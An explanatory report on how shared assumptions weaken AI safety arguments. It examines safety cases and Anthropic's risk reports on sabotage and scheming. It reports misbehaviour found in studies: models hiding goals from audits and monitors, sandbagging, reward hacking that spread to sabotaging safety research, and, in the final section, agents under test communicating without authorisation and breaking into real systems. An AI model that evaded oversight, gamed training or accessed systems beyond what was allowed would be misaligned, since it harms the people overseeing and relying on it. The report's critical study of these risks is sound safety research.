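# How shared assumptions limit the confidence we should place in AI safety arguments

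## What are safety arguments, and what is reasoning inside a paradigm?

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that an AI system, or a way of building one, is unlikely to cause serious harm. Developers use such arguments to decide whether to train or release a model, and regulators use them to judge whether a developer has taken enough care. Researchers also make them for methods that nobody has yet tried on a powerful system. Every safety argument depends on assumptions, such as that a test measures what it is meant to measure, or that a list of the ways harm could occur is complete. When the people who write these arguments and the people who check them belong to the same small community, they tend to share assumptions, and they can all miss a mistake in them.

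### The parts of a safety case

The most formal kind of safety argument is the safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely cited definition from a British defence standard, in which a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

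Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, usually following the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which is maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association. The overall claim is at the top, for example that a braking system is safe enough to fit to a train. The sub-claims below it, if all true, are enough to make it true. The lowest sub-claims rest on evidence such as test results. Engineers record their assumptions and the context, meaning the system and setting that the claim covers, to the side. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning that the argument offers no support for it.

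In the standard's own example of an assumption, an engineer argues that a system is safe because the design eliminates every hazard, and notes beside this step the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". If that assumption is wrong, the argument fails however good its evidence is. Drawing an argument in the notation helps a reader see what the author relies on and dispute it, but SCSC acknowledges that it does nothing to establish that the argument is true.

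*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how the parts might look for an AI model ("frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models). The top claim is that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The sub-claims are that experts have worked out which abilities a model would need to cause such an event, and that this model lacks them. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers who tried to draw the abilities out. The context is that anyone with a free online account can use the model. One assumption is that the model will improve only up to a set limit after release, through better software around it or further training; past that limit, the developer has to write a new case. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since reviewers treat the system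 as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The paper uses the sketch to illustrate the form and does not endorse the reasoning in it.

### Why AI developers took up the form

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Previously, a regulator wrote detailed rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that the plant meets it. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning was that the people who build and run a fast-changing technology know best how to make it safe, and that fixed rules lag behind the state of the art. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after accidents in 1987 and 1988. Safety cases later spread to aerospace and self-driving cars.

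AI developers face the same difficulty more acutely, because nobody can write detailed rules today for a model that will exist in two years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives roughly this reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it recommends that developers make "a strong case for safety" without prescribing how. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before general release once a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards.

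The AI field has borrowed only part of the original safety case practice, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In aerospace, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the aircraft retires. Most published work on AI safety cases starts from a finished model and argues from what testers failed to find in it. Besides citing successful test flights, aerospace engineers can explain how each decision that went into the wing and the engine lowers the risk. An AI developer can explain much less about why a model behaves as it does, and so has to rely more on assumptions about what a passed test means.

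### Arguments about a training method

A safety case covers one system in one setting for a limited time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this time the "deployment window" in *Safety Cases*, and expect the developer to make a new argument when it ends.

Much of the debate about AI safety concerns broader arguments that a certain way of training AI will produce safe systems. These arguments respond to the worry about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. A general alignment argument might run like this. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever in the model produced the answers they liked. What people mean by a good answer is simple enough for a model to learn, so a model trained this way for long enough will come to do what people want. This conclusion covers models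 that nobody has built, and its support comes from theory, analogies with how humans learn, and experiments on weaker models. One well-behaved model is weak evidence for the conclusion, and a badly behaved one may not refute it, because somebody may simply have applied the method carelessly.

The two sorts of argument overlap, because safety cases rely on general claims about training. For example, the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm, in the standard form that Clymer and colleagues set out, depends on the premise that fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) reliably brings out whatever relevant abilities a model has. Without this premise, a model that fails a test might still have the ability being tested. Because the premise is about training in general, if it is false, it undermines every safety case that uses it, whichever company wrote the case and however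 carefully the testers worked.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Philosophers of science have long asked how a whole community can come to rely on the same premise without examining it, and the best-known treatment is Thomas Kuhn's. Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who became a historian of science, built *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) around the idea that scientists in ordinary times work within a "paradigm". He used the word loosely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, techniques, values and view of what the world is made of. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that others model their work on it, such as Ptolemy's calculations of the positions of the planets.

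Exemplars also set the standard of quality. According to Kuhn, scientists judge a new solution largely by how closely it resembles the old ones they admire. A reviewer who learned from the same exemplars as the author therefore judges the work by the author's own standard.

Kuhn called work within a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. Someone doing a crossword expects it to have an answer, and blames their own lack of skill before suspecting the crossword. Kuhn thought scientists in normal times likewise do not set out to test the theories that guide them, and that they ignore results that do not fit, or explain them away if they can. Confidence collapses only when especially troublesome misfits pile up, leading to what Kuhn called a crisis, which may end with a new paradigm. He thought a field needs firm shared commitments to make progress, since researchers without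 them spend their energy arguing over fundamentals.

Kuhn had in mind the natural sciences, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology. AI safety is much younger than any of these, and its researchers still disagree about fundamentals, so by Kuhn's standards it may not have a paradigm yet. This report uses the word more loosely, to mean the set of concepts, methods and standard examples that a research community takes for granted. A single company or school of thought can have a paradigm in this sense even if the wider field does not. Paradigm-internal reasoning means weighing evidence only against the possibilities that a shared paradigm includes. People who reason this way can get each step right and still miss possibilities that the paradigm leaves out.

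### A chatbot that passed 10,000 tests

Suppose a company wants to release a new chatbot to the public. Its staff send it 10,000 test messages, many written to provoke a harmful reply. An automatic grader marks every reply harmless, and the company concludes that the chatbot is safe.

The statistics behind this are reasonable. If the chatbot gave a harmful reply to one message in 100, the chance of a clean run of 10,000 messages would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The staff can also calculate an upper limit on the true rate. A rate *p* gives a clean run with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. So they can say, with the usual 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 replies in 10,000 are harmful. At a million messages a day, there could still be about 300 harmful replies daily. The company can calculate this figure from its own data and decide whether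 to accept it.

But besides the count of passes, the calculation relies on the assumption that the grader can recognise a harmful reply. The staff state this assumption and test it by mixing several hundred replies that people have already judged harmful into the pile. The grader catches nearly all of them. The assumption could still be wrong, but it has passed a test that it might have failed.

They also write down the assumption that the public will send messages much like the test messages. They haven't tested it, because the chatbot has no public users yet. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways in which it could fail. Users may try much harder than the testers did to get round the safeguards. Or some inputs that make the model misbehave badly may be too rare to turn up in testing. If such an input occurs once in a million messages, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, but with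 a million messages a day it will arrive about once a day. Still, anyone who reads the safety case can see this assumption and trust the conclusion less because of it.

The staff graded each reply separately because they, and everyone they would think of asking for a review, have always tested chatbots that way. This assumes that harm comes from individual replies, and nobody writes the assumption down because everyone shares it. But a lonely user who hands every decision to the chatbot over six months may come to harm without receiving a single reply that the grader would mark as harmful. A social worker might quickly spot the assumption. The philosopher Helen Longino gave this sort of reason for wanting critics who do not share a community's assumptions.

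Finally, there may be a way of failing that nobody has thought of. Any failure we can describe is one that somebody has thought of, so an example requires some pretending. Suppose other companies train their models on the chatbot's published replies, and the models pick up a harmful habit that is too faint for any reader to notice in the replies. Suppose also that nobody has ever thought of this possibility. The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the term "unconceived alternatives" for serious rival explanations, or ways of failing, that fit the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of. A chatbot with the faint habit would pass all 10,000 tests just as surely as a harmless one, so passing them gives no reason to think the chatbot is one rather than the other. The social worker cannot help either, because the possibility hasn't occurred to anyone.

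The company's reasoning was paradigm-internal. Its staff compared two hypotheses, that the chatbot is harmless and that it gives visibly harmful replies at some steady rate, and the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the first. They were right about which hypothesis fits the evidence better, but it is very easy to mistake that result for the probability that the chatbot is safe.

People may later question an assumption they once left unstated. It once hardly seemed worth writing down that a model behaves the same way under test as in use, but Anthropic now warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. When a document has a gap, readers often cannot tell whether it reflects an unstated assumption or a possibility nobody had thought of. For example, in a report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon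 filters off*, Anthropic admitted that in its first Risk Report it had not considered the platforms it uses to collect human feedback as a source of risk.

Published safety cases have the same mixture. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers used methods from safety engineering and spent about four person-months on the work. They praised the case as unusually explicit, but still found several "internal and implicit theories" in it. One was that a misaligned model would have to be as good at concealment as the best humans to do severe harm. DeepMind supported this with the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot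 cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short analogy behind that claim, and they knew of counter-examples. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

DeepMind might object that both were accidents, while its case concerned deliberate sabotage. That objection is weak, because a model bent on sabotage could push through the same kind of change without being very good at hiding. The reviewers also could not find other details in the published case, such as whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Because they came from another discipline, they could see these problems with limited help from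 the developer, but they had no comparable way to look for a failure that their own discipline had not conceived of either. This leaves open how confident anyone else should be in an argument that is sound by its authors' standards.

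## What do current safety arguments for AI models assume?

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed safety arguments whose assumptions can be examined. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses four catastrophic risks from the company's models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The report's longest argument concerns sabotage. A model that writes much of a company's code could, for example, tamper with that company's safety research and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight routes to this kind of harm and concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

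Anthropic separates two kinds of misalignment. A model with a dangerous coherent goal pursues it across many situations and carefully hides it. A model with context-dependent misalignment takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and neither pursues nor hides it elsewhere. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goal, but is less sure about context-dependent misalignment, so it assumes that rare forms may exist and relies on safeguards to contain them. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) similarly offered strong reassurance about harm that would take long, reliable effort, but less about harm from a single act.

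Three claims support the conclusion about coherent goals, though Anthropic thinks none would be enough alone. The first is that Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with such a goal. The second is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a broad set of tests and investigations, found no sign of one. The third is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from that assessment. A fourth claim, which supports the case for the safeguards, is that the model is poor at reasoning without writing its reasoning down and at carrying out long, complex plans, so it would struggle to do anything ambitious while people and programs are monitoring it.

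In probability terms, the expectation from training is a starting probability and the assessment is the evidence. The claim about hiding determines how much the evidence counts, because a clean result, such as the chatbot's 10,000 passes, means little if a misaligned model would have passed too.

### From earlier models to the next one

Anthropic expects its new models to behave well partly because its earlier ones did. People had used Claude Opus 4.5 widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. Anthropic argues that if the model had consistently pursued a misaligned goal, someone would probably have noticed warning signs, and nobody did. Because Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in training and abilities, Anthropic considers a dramatic change for the worse unlikely and thinks its assessment would probably have caught a small one.

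The company says that nobody can use the argument to show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument applies only if the previous model had similar training and was not much weaker, and if people watched it closely without seeing warning signs. Even then, someone who tampered with the training data could make the next model different.

Anthropic also raises the most obvious objection, that a misaligned model might decide it cannot risk getting caught and so behave perfectly for months. It replies that models would be very unlikely to become this cautious without some clumsier failure along the way. That is plausible if goals and skills develop slowly and together. But the clean record cannot support this reply, because we would see the same record if a model had become cautious without any clumsy stage.

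Some separate evidence comes from models that Anthropic's researchers deliberately misaligned to study them. Small changes to normal training did not readily produce coherent goals. In one study, the researchers had to use heavy-handed methods to instil a hidden objective, and then much more training to stop the model from readily revealing it. Anthropic counts these results only as "some evidence" because the models were mostly weaker than Opus 4.6.

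### The claim that training tasks are too narrow

Much of a modern model's training consists of scored practice tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Very long or open-ended tasks could reward a model for gathering money, access or influence, and the model could then come to seek these things generally. Anthropic says that it does not use such tasks, and that the tasks it does use are too narrow to reward power-seeking significantly.

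The company describes its check in a footnote. Its researchers knew of no satisfactory definition of "narrow", so they had based the claim on intuition. They then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to score every task environment from 0 (no concern) to 100 (highly concerning), looking for open-ended goals in the outside world and for tasks where gaining resources or avoiding shutdown would help. No environment scored above 18, excluding a small minority on which the grader failed to run.

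This is better than intuition alone, but it is weak evidence. The imaginary company in the chatbot example tested its grader on replies that people had already judged harmful. The footnote mentions no similar trial with tasks that plainly reward power-seeking, so a reader cannot tell whether such a task would have scored 90 or 15. The grader was also the immediate predecessor of the model under review. If both models had developed the same blind spot in training, the grader would be unlikely to notice it. Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand for some other uses of Claude as a grader, but the footnote reports no such check here.

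Even a perfect score would cover only what the tasks appear to reward. The argument also rests on the premise that narrow tasks do not produce broad goals. Anthropic knows of one way this premise could fail, called reward hacking. A model finds a way to score well without doing what the task was meant to teach, and the habit of cheating can spread into general misbehaviour. One countermeasure is "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model in its training instructions that a shortcut is acceptable in this case, so that it does not learn to cheat in general. Anthropic also reports that behaviour related to reward hacking was not significantly more common than in earlier models, despite a large increase in this kind of training, except for a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour when the model operated software through a screen.

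### Could the model have hidden its goals?

Part of the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not hide a goal is that it made ordinary mistakes. It sometimes got dates wrong or deleted files by accident, often in the kind of coding work that Anthropic had trained it hardest to do well. Anthropic reasons that, over a very large number of monitored conversations, such a model would also make mistakes when concealing something.

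More direct evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which researchers tell the model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main job. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning, and 16% of the time when it had no opportunity to reason in writing. Anthropic says this is not strong evidence, because it had no human scores for comparison and had not trained the model specifically for the test. The model might therefore have done better in other circumstances. Anthropic put no trust in the result of a second test, because the researchers had clearly failed to draw out the model's ability.

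The company also tried its audit methods on deliberately misaligned models. In one exercise, an automated audit found the odd behaviour in seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. In another, it rated all four misaligned models as worse than the normal versions. These exercises test the audit in roughly the way the chatbot company tested its grader, though on models weaker than Opus 4.6.

A low score on a test of concealment is reassuring only if the model was trying to succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, is harder to rule out on such tests than in mathematics or coding, where training rewards doing well. It still thinks sandbagging is unlikely, for the same reasons that it expects its training to produce well-behaved models. But one of those reasons is that earlier models were not found to misbehave, which is reassuring only if they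 could not hide their goals either.

The reasoning is not quite circular, because it can be traced back through earlier models to ones too weak to hide anything, and because the blunders are separate evidence. But this works only if each model was close enough in ability to the one before it. If ability jumped between two releases, the newer model might have been able to hide its goals before anyone had seen a clumsy attempt to do so.

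### Events that would undermine the February argument

Anthropic lists 13 claims that it calls "load-bearing", meaning that its conclusion depends on them, and gives at least one event that would cast doubt on each. The purpose is to show when the argument would stop applying to a later model. Nine of them, in shortened form, are:

| Claim | Example of an event that would undermine it |
|---|---|
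| Every model in wide use has had an alignment audit | Anthropic puts a newly fine-tuned model into broad use without one |
| The audit would find dangerous goals in a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 | Researchers build such a model and it gets past the full set of audit methods |
| Tests would detect an ability to deceive the audit | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4.6 on a sabotage test |
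| The model is not much weaker than its training would suggest | Its scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly decline, with no innocent explanation |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | A model works in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have any real view of it |
| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the safeguards | It scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena |
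| People still take part in all critical safety research | A model does nearly all the work in one area and no expert regularly reviews it in depth |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence emerges that a government using Claude relies on any such AI system in this way |
| Progress is gradual | A new model gets five times as many practice attempts in training, or gains as much from its initial training as five times the computing power would bring |

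Few safety arguments include anything this concrete. Anthropic committed in advance to figures such as 60%, 25 staff and a factor of five, which would be awkward to explain away later.

However, some of the events that would cast doubt on the safety argument would be hard to notice if the argument had already failed. For example, a new audit could reveal that a model has dangerous goals, but not if the audit misses them. Other events avoid this problem. Anthropic says it would doubt its audit if a model that had passed it then attempted something egregious and unexpected.

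The table also omits two very important premises: that training tasks are narrow, and that the eight routes cover nearly all the risk. For the first, a move to long, open-ended tasks would be an easy event to name.

### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, had separate headings for opaque reasoning, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", reorganises the argument into eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them deliberately defeat the checks people rely on to see and correct what they do.

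The quantity that the August argument sets out to limit is the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, after allowing for whatever harm safeguards prevent. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

Total risk = risk through the eight routes + risk through other routes + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is the reason for treating the risk through other routes as small. Claim 8 does the same for misalignment that somebody builds in on purpose. The risk through the eight routes is itself a sum over three kinds of misalignment, and for each kind

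Risk = *P* × *H* × *U*

where *P* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *H* is the harm to expect if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The claims then fill in the terms:

| Kind of misalignment | *P* | *H* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have already seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
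| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | *P* × *H* is low (Claim 4) | | Low (Claim 5) |

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, correctly calls the division an accounting identity. The sums would be correct however dangerous the models were, so all the reassurance has to come from the claims. In the middle row, no claim limits the harm, and Anthropic says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to help, so the reassurance there depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

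Claim 3 depends heavily on Claim 1. Misalignment is pervasive if it occurs over a broad enough range of inputs that people would expect to see it in training or testing. If pervasive misalignment exists but is unknown, the most likely explanation is that the model hid it. Two of the four arguments for Claim 3 are that earlier models showed no such misalignment and that the alignment assessment found none. Both lose most of their force if models can hide misalignment well. The other two, about deliberately harmful training and about the actual training process, are less affected because they concern how misalignment arises.

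Claim 4 uses much the same evidence as Claim 3 and weakens with it. For most harm from use inside the company, Claim 5 assumes that a misaligned model would need several attempts, that monitors would cover some of them and notice at least one, and that staff would then act in time. Strong covert capabilities would undermine the assumption that monitors would notice. Claim 6 fails for a similar reason, and thezvi doubts it anyway because a company that has missed pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have contained it. Claim 2 becomes less certain because people might know about only some of the misbehaviour. Claim 8 is the least affected, since it depends partly on whether anyone would want to build in misalignment.

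An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one model in 50 has severe pervasive misalignment, testing catches 95% of such models, and safeguards fail to prevent 30% of the harm. After a clean test, *P* is 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98), or about 0.1%, and *P* × *U* is about 0.03%. Now suppose the models can hide well, so that testing catches only 10% of the misaligned ones and safeguards fail to prevent 90% of the harm. *P* rises to about 1.8% and *P* × *U* to about 1.6%, so the risk is roughly 50 times higher because one false assumption raised two of the three factors.

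According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It also rates the risk through the eight routes as low, although the claims, taken at face value, would make it very low. Anthropic later linked its greater uncertainty to incidents in cybersecurity testing.

The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment can also mislead, because readers who take "context-dependent" to mean "rare" could badly underestimate how common the misalignment is. As thezvi points out, the "context" could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Tests would miss such misalignment, so it would count as context-dependent, yet it could appear throughout ordinary use.

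### Arguments from inability

Anthropic's case about sabotage combines claims about a model's goals with claims about its capabilities. A pure inability argument needs only claims about capabilities. In February, Anthropic made such an argument about the risk that AI would automate research fast enough to upset the balance of power or worsen other dangers. It argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all the research work involved, and that this was enough to make the risk very low.

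Automated tests could no longer provide much support for this argument. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another set, it did about as well as the tasks could measure. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it. They said it could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs.

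Any inability argument, including the standard form that Clymer and colleagues set out, assumes that testing has brought out what the model can do. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on a task that involved making a program run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new software set-up, more than twice what it achieved with the standard one. Testing with only the standard set-up would therefore have understated what the model could do. Anthropic concluded that the tools might be limiting performance more than the model was.

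Researchers can test this assumption by trying harder, and each failed attempt makes it more credible. Their tests can't be conclusive, though, because outsiders may have months after release to find a better method. The survey is weak for a different reason, because it measures what 16 employees of one company expected to be possible.

### An argument that relies on training by debate

Inability arguments stop working as models improve, so researchers have looked for arguments that would still hold for very capable systems. Buhl and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is able to sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent's work may be too advanced for people to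 check directly.

The company in the sketch trains the agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue about whether an answer is right, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that honesty becomes the best strategy. The argument has four main claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
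3. The agent will not become much less honest in use, because the company keeps training it.
4. The agent's job can tolerate some errors.

Each claim depends on something researchers have yet to establish. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so an agent that never tries the best strategies may look skilled without having learned them. The first claim therefore requires some guarantee that the agent explores enough. The second claim fails if a debater can make a false argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the flaw, or if judges make mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit. The fourth claim rules out using the model for work in which a few errors could cause a disaster.

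Anthropic's argument assumes that the agent is bad at hiding things, whereas Buhl and her co-authors rely on much stronger assumptions about what training produces. They describe these assumptions as open research problems and offer their sketch as a guide to what researchers would have to prove.

### Five families of assumptions

Most of the important assumptions in these arguments fall into five families: continuity between models, training dynamics (how training changes a model's behaviour and goals), the detectability of bad behaviour, gradual progress, and the completeness of the threat model. They differ in how explicit and how testable they are.

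Anthropic openly states the continuity assumption and its conditions. Anthropic can partly test the assumption by running the same assessment on each new model and its predecessor. The comparison covers only the situations in the assessment, so it provides little evidence about jobs that neither model has done before.

Assumptions about training dynamics are also explicit, but they have been tested less thoroughly. The environment scores, the counts of reward hacking and the deliberately misaligned models all provide relevant evidence. Researchers could learn more by training several small models on narrower and broader tasks and comparing the resulting goals, though they would still have to assume that large models respond in the same way. Outsiders usually cannot run even the simpler checks, because they do not have the training environments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the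 August argument for the research organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Detectability has been tested the most, and it supports the most other claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence about a model subverting its developers: training did not reward subversion, strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Without the fourth claim, a developer can hardly make the third, because it knows only that nobody saw an attempt. Exercises with deliberately misaligned models test detection directly, but only for kinds of misalignment that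 researchers know how to create. The assumption may also become less true over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Anthropic's argument assumes that progress is gradual, so that each model is similar enough to the last for the record of earlier models to count as evidence. Anthropic states this assumption and gives it a numerical limit, the factor of five in the table. The limit applies mostly to training inputs, and a steady increase in those can still produce a sudden new ability. The company also tracks how fast its models improve. In February it estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year. In August it listed among the argument's limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

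The completeness of the threat model is the hardest of the five to test. In February Anthropic wrote that it did not think anyone deeply understood the range of possible risks. It claimed only that its eight routes, together with others the same safeguards would address, covered the vast majority of the risk. By August Anthropic had made the sufficiency of its threat modelling a numbered claim, and none of the four limitations it lists for the argument directly concerns that claim. Researchers can test whether an audit detects a misaligned model they have planted, but they cannot run a similar test for routes to harm they have not thought of. An unexpected incident could show that the list was incomplete, but only after the fact.

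## How have these assumptions held up against evidence?

Some of the most useful evidence about these assumptions comes from results that surprised the researchers who obtained them. In 2025, three experiments showed that training could change a model in ways few had expected. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents being tested had acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

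### Narrow training with broad effects

Anthropic's February argument depends on the premise that narrow training tasks do not give a model broad goals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe an exception. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

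Insecure code alone did not cause the change. When the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code, but its other answers stayed normal. In another version of the experiment, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen only normal answers.

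Before publishing, the team gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that they found the real results highly surprising. The survey shows that they thought the effect unlikely, but not how many would have thought of it unaided, since the list suggested it to them. The team had come across the effect by accident. Within months of publication, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

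Betley and colleagues deliberately chose their bad examples, so a developer could reply that nobody would train a real model that way. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, weakened this reply in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training in which those cheats worked. Once the model was cheating regularly, it did worse on all their tests of misalignment, although they had not trained it in any of the behaviors they tested. When they asked it to help code a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

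Standard safety training, which used chat-like conversations, helped produce context-dependent misalignment. The model behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned in longer tasks with software tools. Inoculation prompting worked much better, cutting the misalignment by 75–90% even though the model still cheated almost every time.

This result was less surprising. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that a model trained on milder kinds of gaming sometimes went on to tamper with its own reward, though only in 45 of 32,768 trials. Researchers had therefore thought of the possibility, but the early figures made it look very rare. In the later study, MacDiarmid's team had also made cheating more likely than usual by supplying the documents and picking vulnerable tasks.

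The premise about narrow tasks therefore needs the condition that the model does not learn to cheat at them. Anthropic's February report allowed for this by counting reward hacking. But its check of the task environments covered open-ended goals and rewards for gaining resources, and a narrow coding task with a loophole could score close to zero on both.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train one model on text written by another, after removing anything objectionable. This precaution relies on dangerous traits being visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass between models without being visible. They told a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. The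 copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The student gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even though they had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. This result is a real counterpart to the faint habit in the chatbot example.

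The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same internal settings, and the teacher's training has then moved its settings a small distance in a direction *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the settings. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly a multiple of *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

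*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the input was about. With different starting points, the student has a different *J*, and the result no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, but the experiments show the same tendency over full training runs.

Cloud and colleagues call the phenomenon surprising, but that is weaker evidence of what researchers expected than a survey taken beforehand would be. Part of the idea was already ten years old. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to imitate a larger one on handwritten digits, leaving every 3 out of the training data. After a small correction, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Still, that result is far from suggesting that a model could pick up malice from a filtered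 list of numbers.

### Agents that reached real systems

By late July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar says OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this.

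OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records of cybersecurity tests. An outside firm, Irregular, built these tests, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic has now described four incidents in which a model broke into real systems.

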